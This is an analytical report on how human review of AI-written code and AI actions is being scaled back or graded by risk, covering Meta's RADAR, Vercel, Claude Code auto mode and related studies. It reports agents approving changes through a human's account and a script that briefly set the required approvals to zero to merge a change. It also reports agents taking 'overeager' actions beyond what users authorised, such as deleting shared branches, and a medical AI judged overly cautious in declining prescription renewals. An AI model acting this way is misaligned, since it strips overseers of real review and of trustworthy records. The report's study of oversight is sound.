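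A record can also go out of date when the company changes the software. Doctronic's AI passed the renewals it declined to physicians, who judged 31% of those cases "overly cautious". The other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more. The newly approved cases would be ones the AI used to leave to physicians, so its earlier record of approvals is little evidence of how well it would handle them. Doctronic's stages count patients from the start of the pilot and don't restart after an update. The state can change or cancel the pilot at any time, but the agreement sets no error rate at which physicians would go back to approving every renewal.

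## Code review when AI writes most of the changes

Utah decided in advance when physicians would start to review fewer of the AI's prescriptions. At some software companies, human review has shrunk without much of a plan, because AI tools write code faster than people can read it.

### How code review works

Programmers usually propose a change to shared code by opening a pull request, which shows the lines they want to add or remove. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual process, in which colleagues read and comment on the lines, the author revises the change, and the reviewers eventually accept or reject it. Someone then merges an accepted change into the shared code. Review at this stage covers the finished change, rather than each command an agent runs while writing it. It is meant partly to catch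 faults and partly to make sure that more than one person understands the code.

A reviewer can also approve a pull request without commenting. The record of that approval looks the same whether the reviewer read the change carefully or not at all. If a merged change turns out to be bad, a programmer can revert it by merging another change that undoes it.

### A company that asked for twice the output

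In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened, using records of 196,212 pull requests and 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

When the company reached its target after ten months, about 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI-written. The company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled.

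| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Nearly all of the lost human review was substantive, meaning the reviewer wrote something. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but silently approved roughly twice as many as before.

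The percentages understate the change because the company now had about 310 pull requests for every 100 it used to handle. On these figures, the number that received a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

The study gives no sign that the company chose those 99 because they could do little harm. Late in the period, the company began to approve some changes automatically after an AI review. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can skip human review and track the code that people no longer look at.

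Skipping review for some changes also did not end the delays for those that still got a thorough review. Before the surge, 90% of the thoroughly reviewed changes were finished within about 63 hours. The time to finish 90% of them peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026.

### What a stable revert rate can show

The share of pull requests that the company reverted fell slightly. If the lost review had been catching many serious faults, that share might have risen.

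One explanation is that the lost review added little. About half of all pull requests already got only silent approval, and the AI reviewers may have caught many of the faults that people used to find. He and colleagues also checked whether AI-written changes led to more bug fixes soon afterward. Authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the week after merging an AI-written change than after merging another change. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general, and there is no clear sign that they spent extra time fixing mistakes.

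The other explanation is that the revert rate doesn't count slow damage. Programmers revert a change only if they notice a fault, trace it to that change and decide that undoing the change is easier than fixing it. Code that duplicates an existing function, or that nobody on the team understands, can make later work harder for years without anyone reverting it. A security hole may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it, and reverting the code then won't recover stolen data. The revert rate also doesn't measure how serious each fault was.

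Two of the study's other figures make the stable revert rate less reassuring. Reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold with AI use. The rate didn't go up because pull requests rose faster, by 1.8-fold, but customers are affected by the number of bad changes, not their share of the total. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold. AI may have made old bugs easier to fix, or it may have introduced new ones, and the researchers couldn't tell because they had no access to the company's bug reports. Some of the rise may also come from AI tools labelling fixes more clearly than people do.

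He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop, which seems right. The revert rate is much weaker evidence about rare, serious errors. The company could learn more by auditing a sample of the changes nobody reviewed.

### The same attention spread over more code

Public AI projects show a similar pattern. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined pull requests from 224 organisations on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They compared early 2024, when they could detect no AI-written pull requests, with the nine months to June 2026.

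By the end of the period, the number of comments human reviewers wrote per 1,000 lines of code had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for pull requests with signs of AI use, and to 46% for the others. Over the same period, the amount of code a typical regular contributor submitted nearly tripled, rising 183%. If reviewers had written the same number of comments as before, that growth alone would have cut the rate to about 35% of its early-2024 level. Reviewers therefore probably wrote about as many comments as before, or slightly more, across much more code.

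The drop in comments doesn't prove that reviewers read less carefully. AI often writes longer code for the same job, which lowers the number of comments per line, and AI reviewers may now make the routine comments that people used to. The comparison between the two groups is also imprecise, because the researchers could detect AI use in only 17% of pull requests and the "other" group probably includes plenty of AI-written code.

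The share of pull requests that got any human review fell less than the comment rate. It stayed near 80% for pull requests without signs of AI use. It was lowest for 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter, falling from about 50% to below 30%.

Bodkin and colleagues propose a check on whether anyone still understands the code. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work and question the people responsible for it, who would have to answer without AI. If they couldn't explain it, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it. If a quarter of a lab's projects would fail, auditing 17 at random would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. Nobody has tried these audits yet, but they would reveal a gradual loss of understanding that doesn't show up in reverts.

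### Whether reviewers get used to agents' code

Reviewers might also change how they judge AI-written code as they see more of it. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents in public projects. Their 11,429 reviews date from January to July 2025, when agents were much weaker than today's.

The researchers put each person's reviews in order and divided them into tenths.

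| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and comments fell by 22%. Comparing the first half of each person's reviews with the second half gives a smaller rise in approvals, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest stayed the same.

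To see whether reviewers were becoming more lenient overall, Yu and colleagues collected reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January, reviewers approved 38% of the human-written changes and 31% of the agents' changes. By June, they approved 29% of the human-written changes, about 10 points below the approval rate for the agents' changes.

This comparison is weaker than it first appears because it measures approval by calendar month for the whole group, while the main result follows each person's growing experience. Only 26 reviewers had enough reviews of agents' code in both periods for the researchers to follow them individually. The mix of work may also have changed. If programmers gave more of the easy tasks to agents, the remaining human-written changes would be harder to approve, even if reviewers' standards stayed the same.

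Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which reviewers look less closely after many uneventful approvals. Their main evidence is that the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. They argue that reviewers with good reason to trust the agents would approve more often but inspect the code just as thoroughly.

That argument isn't convincing. A reviewer who has good reason to trust an agent can sensibly spend less time on its code. Better code also gives reviewers less to comment on, and reviewers usually write fewer comments when they approve a change than when they ask for revisions. Approvals and comments would therefore move in opposite directions under either explanation.

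The researchers make a stronger case that reviewers' growing trust wasn't justified when they try to separate experience from the date. Approvals tracked each reviewer's experience more closely than the date, whereas they should have tracked the date if they rose because companies kept improving their agents. Reviewers who worked with several agents also became more approving of Copilot, Devin and Codex by similar amounts, so an improvement in one agent can't explain the change. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the effects of experience and date are hard to separate over seven months. Reviewers may also have learned to give agents better instructions, in which case the code they saw would have improved with their experience.

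Nobody measured the quality of the code, so the study can't show whether experienced reviewers approve more changes because of habituation, justified trust, or both. If agents improve, faults will become rarer, and reviewers could miss a larger share of them because of the low-prevalence effect. Planting known faults in the review queue would be a better test. If experienced reviewers caught as many of them as new reviewers did, their higher approval rate would be less worrying.

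### Approvals that an agent submitted

All these figures are based on the assumption that an approval from a person's account came from that person. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) shows how this assumption failed at Bashi AI, a London startup that makes loan-analysis software. Manji was the company's technical lead and ran many coding agents at once, mostly through his own GitHub account.

The company was preparing for a security audit and wanted to show that a second person had approved every change. From October 3 to 16, 2026, people and agents merged 263 changes into the main code, excluding routine bot updates. Every change had passed its tests and had an approval from an account other than the author's. But for 71 of them (27%), an agent had submitted the only valid approval through Manji's account. In 57 of those 71, the change itself also showed signs of an agent's work.

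An auditor would see two people's names on each of these changes. Manji says he made some of the decisions himself and left others to the agents, but kept no record of which were which. The company therefore can't establish whether anyone looked at the changes behind the 71 approvals.

The other 192 changes had approvals from two engineers' accounts, and agents were involved there too. One engineer used agents to read the code, run the tests and draft the review, then checked their findings and decided whether to approve. This may be a good use of limited time, but someone who checks only an agent's findings may miss what the agent overlooked. Both engineers said review was most useful when they tested a change against something outside the code they were reviewing. In one case, an engineer ran a test five times and it failed three times, although the automatic checks had passed.

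The agents could also weaken the rule. In late September, before the company began enforcing it consistently, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged a change and restored the rule ten seconds later. Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts, counting only people's approvals and letting only people change the rules.

Manji's findings come from one three-person team, but they suggest a problem with larger studies. He et al. identified automated reviews by their account names and by patterns in their activity and text. They could easily have counted an agent's approval without comment from an engineer's account as human, so the true share of changes that a person reviewed may have been below 68%.

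### When AI authorship triggers stricter review

Many reviewers say they are stricter with code because AI wrote it. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people with code review experience, asking how likely they were to accept different kinds of change without further explanation, assuming that the automatic tests had passed.

| Type of change | Likely to accept if a person wrote it | Likely to accept if AI wrote it |
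|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86% | 74% |
| Documentation | 85% | 67% |
| New tests | 79% | 62% |
| Reorganising code without changing what it does | 52% | 20% |
| Performance | 23% | 12% |
| Code that runs several tasks at once | 12% | 11% |
| Complex new feature | 12% | 8% |
| Login and security | 8% | 5% |

Respondents were stricter with AI for all eight types, even documentation. Rahman and colleagues caution that these gaps are upper limits on the effect of authorship, because the question about AI always came second and had slightly different wording.

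The type of change mattered much more than who wrote it. Respondents were far more willing to accept an AI's cleanup than a person's security change. They already seem to match their review roughly to a change's consequences, but to be less willing to accept the same type of change if an AI wrote it. This difference is large for changes in the middle of the table, such as reorganised code, which is supposed to behave exactly as before. Tests may miss a subtle difference in its behaviour.

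A second paper on what appears to be the same survey, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), gives the reviewers' reasons. About 61% said they required more evidence for AI-written changes. 44% would block an AI-written change if they ran out of time while still unsure about part of it, compared with 19% for a change written by a person.

Of the 158 respondents who explained why AI-written changes were harder to approve, 41% said that AI lacked knowledge of the project. About 30% mentioned unclear intentions, about 30% said that nobody could properly answer for the code, and 29% said that the code could look right and still be wrong.

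Some of these reasons are good. Reviewers often judge how carefully to read a change by who wrote it, and 78% of respondents said that an author's track record affected their trust in human-written code. A good record is less informative if the author may have submitted code they haven't read. One of the 24 developers whom Newman and colleagues interviewed at a large software company said that every change now needed as much scrutiny as an intern's. When reviewers can't tell how much of a change AI wrote or how well its author understands it, they lose one way to estimate how likely an error is. An error may also do more damage if nobody understands the code well enough to repair it quickly.

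But those are reasons to ask whether the author understands the change and has tested it. They don't justify the same extra checks for every AI-written change, and Rahman and colleagues warn that automatic extra checks could waste effort on work that someone has already validated. AI authorship also becomes less useful for deciding which changes need more review as it becomes more common. At the company that doubled its output, a rule to review AI-written code more strictly would have applied to about 90% of pull requests, which is close to reviewing everything the same way.

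What people say in surveys may differ from what they do. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions labelled as human or AI work. The label had no detectable effect, although developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. A study of real reviews by He and colleagues did find a modest difference. Compared with other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments and took 20% longer to merge after the first human review. Reviewers may therefore be somewhat stricter with AI-written code, even as its growing volume leaves them less time for each change.

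Newman and colleagues also surveyed 2,590 developers at the same large company in July and August 2026. About 35% of those who answered the question said their reviews were less thorough than they wanted at least half the time. Forty-seven percent said this had become more common since AI began writing code, and 19% said it had become less common. Most of those who used AI to help with reviews thought it made their reviews faster and better, but users found it no easier to keep up with the volume. Only 9% of the developers who received the survey responded, and those struggling with review may have been more likely to answer.

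When asked how they coped, 57% said they chose which parts of a change to look at, and 36% said they assessed its risk to decide how much attention it needed. Many reviewers are therefore already deciding informally how closely to review each change. Two reviewers may judge the same change differently, and their employer has no record of what they skipped. It would have that record if it sorted changes by risk before review, as Meta does.

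## Meta's sorting of code changes by risk

Meta uses a system called RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) to merge code changes that look safe without waiting for human review and send the rest to reviewers. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and its results. Meta introduced RADAR because the average programmer was producing 51% more changes than a year earlier, mostly with the help of AI agents, and reviewers were falling behind.

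### One change's path through RADAR

Suppose an AI agent proposes deleting a function that no other code uses. RADAR first checks where the change came from. In this case, it came from RACER, Meta's tool for routine coding work. With RACER, an engineer writes a reusable prompt called a runbook, and an AI agent follows it.

A runbook's changes can skip human review only if, over the previous 60 days, they caused no production incidents and people reverted or rejected few of them. Meta also requires a minimum number of merged changes, because a runbook with few changes could avoid incidents by chance. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) reports that about two in a thousand changes at Meta cause an outage. At that rate, a runbook no safer than average would have a 30% chance of making 600 changes without causing an outage.

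Meta also caps how many changes a runbook can merge each day without human review. The caps range from 10 to 2,000, and the highest go to runbooks with established safety records. A faulty prompt can put the same error into every change it produces, and the caps limit how far that error can spread.

Some code always goes to a human reviewer, however safe the change looks. RADAR excludes open-source code, code subject to US legal controls on financial reporting, and code for which Meta already requires additional reviews. Meta also permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or work on sensitive areas.

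If none of these exclusions applies, RADAR checks the change's Diff Risk Score, a prediction of how likely the change is to cause an incident. An AI reviewer then reads the code and sorts each part of the change into categories. Deleting unused code, adding tests and fixing formatting count as safe, while possible bugs, security holes and large structural changes count as risks. The AI reviewer approves the change only if every part falls into a safe category and the reviewer's confidence is at least 8 out of 10. The change must also pass automated tests and other fixed checks.

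If a change passes every stage, RADAR merges it after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. A change that fails any stage goes to ordinary human review.

The process differs slightly for changes by human authors. An author who has a suitable role and whose team has someone on call for problems can merge a change immediately if it passes the checks, and a colleague reviews it afterwards. A change that passes a stricter set of checks may not need the later review either. Authors can always choose to wait for a human review before merging.

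### What the Diff Risk Score measures

Meta's *The state of the research* (2025) describes the score as the likelihood that a change will cause a production incident, which the company calls a SEV. According to *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024), a SEV can be a core function failing with no workaround, many customers reporting the same critical problem, or an important fault in privacy, security, pricing or billing.

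This definition sets a minimum severity, so the score partly reflects consequences. Above that minimum, though, every incident counts the same, whether it is a brief outage or a leak of private data.

To build the score, Meta trained a language model on past changes and whether each had caused an incident. The model takes a new change's title, test plan and code as input and outputs 1 for "will cause an incident" or 0 for "won't". The score is the probability it assigns to 1.

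RADAR's thresholds are percentiles of this score. P5 lets through only the 5% of changes with the lowest predicted risk, P20 the lowest 20%, and P50 the lowest half.

| Source of the change | Usual threshold |
|---|---|
| Human author | P5 |
| Automated source without special approval | P20 |
| RACER runbook with a strong safety record | P50 |
| Script that makes a fully specified edit | None, because engineers vet the script once |

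RADAR is therefore more lenient with automated changes than with human ones, whereas programmers in the survey by Rahman and colleagues said they were stricter with AI. Meta's approach makes sense when a tool has a track record on one narrow task, since a person's next change could be almost anything. But the distinction between automated and human changes is becoming less clear because people use AI to write changes they submit under their own names.

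A percentile threshold also doesn't hold constant the level of risk Meta accepts. If every change became twice as risky and Meta recalculated the ranks, the same share would still qualify. Each organisation within Meta can set its own thresholds, and one effectively ignores the score for automated changes and relies on the AI reviewer instead.

### What RADAR's results can show

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them by the time Adams and colleagues wrote their paper. The changes it reviewed had one third the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth the incident rate.

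These figures don't show that skipping human review was safe, because RADAR picked the changes for their low risk. Similarly, a hospital that sent its healthiest patients home would find that they died less often than the patients it kept. To learn whether sending them home was safe, the hospital would need to know how the same patients would have fared if they had stayed.

In a test that predates RADAR, Abreu and colleagues scored 181,052 changes from 2023 for risk and found that the safest half contained only 11.5% of those that caused incidents, so incidents were nearly eight times as common in the riskier half. RADAR selects more narrowly, with stricter thresholds for many sources, excluded areas, and an AI reviewer that favours simple edits such as deleting unused code. Much of the fiftyfold difference could come from this selection. Human review might still have prevented some of the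 incidents that remained.

The rates also cover all the changes that RADAR reviewed, including about 200,000 that it didn't merge. People may have reviewed many of those, and any that never merged could not have caused an incident. If every incident came from a change that RADAR merged, the incident rate for those changes would be about one thirty-first of the rate elsewhere. Likewise, their revert rate could be just over half the rate elsewhere. Both would still be low, but higher than the published figures.

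According to a footnote, experts examined all the incidents from these changes and apparently judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. This is encouraging, but outsiders can't check the judgement, and it doesn't cover the changes that programmers reverted.

Meta later relaxed one of its thresholds from P25 to P50, and Adams and colleagues report that this did not make the system less safe. But the revert and incident rates they give cover all 535,290 changes, so readers can't use them to compare the periods before and after the switch.

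A better test would send a random sample of the changes that RADAR approves to human reviewers anyway. The sample would have to be very large to compare incident rates. If two in a thousand ordinary changes cause an incident, RADAR's rate is around 4 in 100,000, so a trial with 100,000 changes in each group would produce only about four incidents per group on average. Reverts are a more practical measure, and Meta could also count the serious faults that reviewers found in the sample.

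RADAR seems to save time. The paper says that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%" compared with human review, which can't be literally true because a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. DX's *what are code reviews even for* takes it to mean that RADAR was 3.3 times as fast, a reduction of about 70%. The median time that changes spent waiting for and undergoing review fell by 35%.

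### An extra reviewer for the riskiest changes

Graded review should also give more attention to dangerous changes, and Meta has tested this part more rigorously. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, reports a five-week randomised trial on 15,794 changes scored in the riskiest 5%.

About half of the changes went through ordinary review. For the others, software added a reviewer who knew the code or had worked with the author. If the author tried to merge without approval from that person or another highly recommended reviewer, a warning appeared. The author could bypass the warning by giving a reason.

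| Outcome | Relative increase with the extra reviewer and warning |
|---|---|
| Share of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold | 9.56% |
| Share of changes that authors abandoned | 13.09% |
| Number of comments | 6.18% |
| Time reviewers spent actively looking at the change | 0.97% |
| Time from first publishing the change to merging it | 0.45% |

These are relative increases. For example, if 20% of changes would normally have fallen below the threshold, an increase of 9.56% would raise that to about 22%. The extra review added only 0.45% to what the paper calls "reviewing time", which covers the whole period until a change merges, including time when nobody is looking at it.

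Paraspatki and colleagues acknowledge that the main result is a change in a score, not a count of incidents prevented. An author can lower the score by fixing dangerous code, but might also lower it by describing the same code differently. Liu and colleagues show an example in which an author receives a warning that the test plan is too short and a recommendation to split the work into smaller changes. An author in a hurry could write a longer plan without running any more tests. Authors also had a reason to try this, because they no longer needed the extra reviewer once the score fell below the threshold.

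The trial was probably too small to detect a modest fall in incidents. If the score worked as well as it did in Abreu's test, each group would have had roughly 70 to 80 incidents, and only a fall of about 30% or more would have been clearly distinguishable from chance. Meta could still track the code changes from this trial, or run a longer one.

In a second trial, on 5,372 changes, Meta replaced the software that recommended reviewers with a version designed for risky changes, with mixed results. The recommended reviewers wrote 9.94% more comments and approved 7.77% more changes, but there was no clear difference in how many changes ended up below the threshold.

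Reviewers may also need help finding the dangerous part of a change. Liu and colleagues tested software that highlights the sections the risk model focused on. They tested it on past changes for which experts had identified the lines that caused an outage. The top two highlighted sections included some of those lines in 54% of cases, so a reviewer who read just those sections would have missed the fault almost half the time. Of the 55 pieces of feedback from engineers who saw the highlights, 48 were negative. Some engineers complained that the software had highlighted test files or routine code.

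The best evidence on actual incidents comes from a holiday period. Meta used to stop most changes at busy times, when an outage would affect more people and fewer engineers were available to fix it. In winter 2023, it used an earlier risk model to hold back only the riskiest 16% of changes, and programmers still merged some of those after giving a reason. Mockus, Abreu and colleagues (2025) report in *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* that programmers merged 42% more changes than in the previous winter, while incidents fell by 52%. Other things may have differed between the two winters, and delaying a change isn't the same as reviewing it more carefully. Even so, the result suggests the model identified many of the dangerous changes.

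### Predicted incidents, sensitive areas and dependent code

Predicting incidents requires a long record of past ones, which most companies don't have. A simpler method is to list the areas where a mistake would be serious. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes how the web-hosting company does this for a repository that gets over 400 pull requests a week.

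A language model labels each change as high or low risk. Changes to payments, authentication (how users prove who they are), security, infrastructure or data integrity count as high-risk and need a person's approval. Changes to styling, documentation and tests count as low-risk and can merge without one. Two fixed rules override the model's label: any change to 100 or more files is high-risk, and changes to certain protected parts of the code always need human review.

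Of the low-risk changes, 671 merged without review and none were reverted. Engineers chose to have another 513 reviewed, and two of those were reverted. This comparison is fairer than Meta's because the model had put both groups in the same tier. But the difference could easily be due to chance, and engineers may have asked for review when they were less sure of their work.

Vercel also decided in advance when it would stop the experiment. One trigger was a revert rate above 5.1%, three times the usual rate. Utah's agreement with Doctronic has no comparable limit.

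The only incident during Vercel's experiment came from a change that the model had correctly marked as high-risk and a person had then reviewed and approved. Better sorting would not have prevented it, because the failure was in the human review.

There are some signs that reviewers used the time they saved well. Their load fell from 13 changes a week to just over five, and large high-risk changes waited 9 hours for a first review instead of almost 25. Security concerns appeared in 27% of reviews, up from 6%, though some may have come up because reviewers saw the high-risk label and knew what to look for. But reviewers still rubber-stamped 11.9% of high-risk changes, barely down from 12.4%, so not all of them used the extra time.

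The model also misroutes some changes. It marks 93% of changes involving data integrity and 92% of those involving security as high-risk, so 7–8% go into the lower tier. Some of those may be harmless, but as the earlier arithmetic showed, even a few misrouted outputs can account for much of the harm. An author might also misroute a change deliberately, since the model reads text they wrote. Vercel removes invisible characters that could hide instructions to the model and never automatically approves changes from untrusted authors.

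Another approach looks at how much other code relies on the part that changed. Tiwari, Vass and Singh (2026), in *Assay*, present a tool that divides a program into modules, usually one per folder, and gives each a risk score:

risk = ½ × min(1, commits in the last 90 days ÷ 20) + ½ × min(1, dependent modules ÷ 10)

A commit is a saved change, and a dependent module is one that directly uses the module in question. The first half of the formula measures how often the code changes, and the second approximates how costly a mistake would be. In FastAPI, a popular tool for building web services, the module called "tests" had 18 commits and 41 dependents. Its score is:

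½ × 18/20 + ½ × 1 = 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95

Assay sets the level of review by combining this score with the number of modules that a change could affect, directly or indirectly. An edit to FastAPI's core could affect 177 of its 195 modules, so a person must approve it. Only eight modules are in this top level. Edits to 149 others need only pass tests on the module itself.

The formula needs no incident history, but it defines the harm from an error narrowly. A payments module with two commits in 90 days and no dependents would score only 0.05, even though an error there could charge every customer twice. FastAPI's tests module scores 0.95, although a mistake in a test usually doesn't affect users directly. Tiwari and colleagues did not test the formula against real incidents.

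Before it had a risk model, Meta asked experts to list the parts of the code that needed extra care during busy periods. Mockus and colleagues compared how many past incidents the experts' list and the risk model would each have flagged.

| Method | Changes flagged | Incident-causing changes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 27.3% | 27.3% |
| Areas that experts named | 27.3% | 38% |
| Model of risky files | 27.3% | 56% |
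| Model of risky changes | 27.3% | 60.8% |

The experts' list did only somewhat better than chance, partly because it flagged every change in a sensitive area, even one that only edited a comment. But this test counts all incidents equally, and Meta had asked the experts, in part, which code was most important. Their list may have caught a larger share of the total harm than of the incidents. Checking this would require a measure of how bad each incident was.

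Mockus and colleagues also tested a measure related to Assay's, based on how central the changed files were in the network of code that calls other code. It didn't help predict incidents once the model included other factors, such as whether the files had been involved in an earlier incident (p = 0.71). This doesn't rule out Assay's approach, because mistakes in widely used code could be much more damaging even if they are no more likely.

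| Method | A dangerous change it could miss |
|---|---|
| Predicted incidents (Meta) | A rare but catastrophic error in code with no history of incidents |
| Named sensitive areas (Vercel) | A change outside those areas that affects them indirectly |
| Dependent modules (Assay) | An error in important code that few other modules use |

The methods have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to combine them. RADAR already partly does this by sending code under financial-reporting controls to a person whatever its score. A company without enough past incidents to train a model could start with a list of sensitive areas and add checks for widely used code.

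### Small changes with large effects

A one-line change can set a price to zero or give every user administrator powers, but some ways of measuring risk make such changes look safer than they are. In the model that Mockus and colleagues built, the number of lines changed was one of the strongest predictors of an incident. That is useful on average, but a small change to code with a clean history could get a low risk score regardless of what the change did. Meta's newer model takes the code itself as input, so it is more likely to flag small changes that are dangerous.

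The advice to split large changes could also backfire, because a system that scores the parts separately might approve them all. Scoring related changes together would help, as would counting how many changes an author has recently merged in the same area.

Vercel treats a new feature as low-risk if the code includes a switch that keeps it turned off, which is reasonable because users can't reach the feature yet. Turning it on later may take only one line. If the reviewer looks only at that line, the feature could reach every customer without anyone having reviewed its code. The change that turns it on should therefore get the level of review that the whole feature needs.

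### What programmers no longer learn from review

Skipping review saves time, but fewer people learn the code. When RADAR merges a change from an AI agent, possibly nobody has read it.

Adams and colleagues say that this trade-off is currently favourable, because the changes RADAR handles differ from those that people usually review. They mention a supporting network analysis but don't present its results. They warn that the balance may shift as RADAR covers more changes.

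Engineers at Vercel still voluntarily reviewed 43% of the low-risk changes, and the company says some teams did so to share knowledge. About 70% of those reviews contained no comments, so how much anyone learned from them is unclear. The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose would test understanding more directly, particularly for code that only AI has written and reviewed. If a team could no longer explain such code, its company could require human review of it again, even if the changes rarely caused incidents.

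## Permission prompts in a coding agent

Meta and Vercel review code after someone has written it. A coding agent can do damage earlier, because it runs commands on its user's computer while it works. If one of those commands deletes a database, the finished code won't show it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, launched with nearly uniform review: it could read files freely, but it needed the user's permission to change a file, run a command or use the network.

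### What users did with the prompts

For each of these actions, the agent stopped and asked the user to approve or refuse. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that approval fatigue appeared within weeks. Users approved about 93% of prompts in figures from early 2026 and 97% by August.

Users' settings suggest more strongly than a high approval rate does that many weren't checking every command. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule that lets matching commands run without a prompt. Some rules are narrow, such as one that lets the agent run a project's tests. But 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as broad because a Python program can delete files too.

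Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who wrote rules. If they are percentages of all users, nearly half had given the agent a way around the prompts. If they cover only those who wrote rules, about a quarter of all users had. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips almost all prompts. The 97% therefore covers only the prompts that users hadn't switched off.

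Claude Code can write a plan before it changes anything. Users rejected 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of the prompts for single actions. Part of the gap is because users can reject a plan by choosing to keep planning and telling the agent what to change, so a rejected plan may only need a revision. Even so, users have to read a plan to know they want it changed.

A plan is also easier to judge because it is in ordinary language and concerns choices the user has probably thought about. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to classify decisions in about 400,000 sessions, and found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Someone who didn't choose a command, and may not know what it does, has little to check it against.

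In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. The most common reason for stepping in was that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%). Only 34% stepped in because it was about to run a risky command. About 64% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code. These figures are self-reported, and approving a familiar command quickly can be reasonable.

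Reading a plan is a good way to catch a misunderstanding, but it won't catch every dangerous command. A plan to remove old test data can be sensible even if the command that carries it out deletes the wrong database.

### How auto mode sorts actions

In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which software decides whether to allow each action. It became the default for new sessions on several plans on August 14. By late November, according to Anthropic's documentation, it was the default on every plan for people working in a terminal or the VS Code editor.

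| Action | Check before it happens |
|---|---|
| Reading and searching files | None |
| Editing files inside the project | None, since the user can inspect and undo edits later |
| Most other actions, including commands and web requests | A classifier allows or blocks the action |

Exceptions, such as edits to certain protected files, do go to the classifier, a second AI model that assesses what an action would do, whether anyone could undo it and whether the user authorised it. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision.

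Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident from the company's log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the code), and the agent began deleting branches on the shared server. Auto mode should block this, because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. By default it also blocks the agent from approving its own pull request, the kind of approval that left Bashi AI unable to show who had reviewed its code.

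The classifier judges most commands by their text. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same command can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. Anthropic has dealt with one common case: before running a command that would discard unsaved work, Claude Code now checks for such work and passes the result to the classifier.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and usually looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the prompts return. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes.

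### What the classifier gets wrong

Anthropic published error rates for the launch version in March 2026. It tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real "overeager" actions, where the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. The classifier first runs a quick check to flag doubtful actions, then a slower one to reconsider those.

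| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage nearly eliminates false blocks, but it also releases some dangerous actions that the first had caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm those actions could do. A false block usually leads to one retry, so for the most destructive commands it might be better to make the first stage's decision final. The 17% is imprecise because it represents only about nine of 52 actions, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

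In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) hasn't agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite the code's shared history. Estimating the consequences better wouldn't fix this kind of error.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested Claude Code's auto mode on 128 requests, many of them deliberately vague about what it was allowed to act on. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authorisation. The researchers say this figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they designed the requests to be difficult and used an older model than today's.

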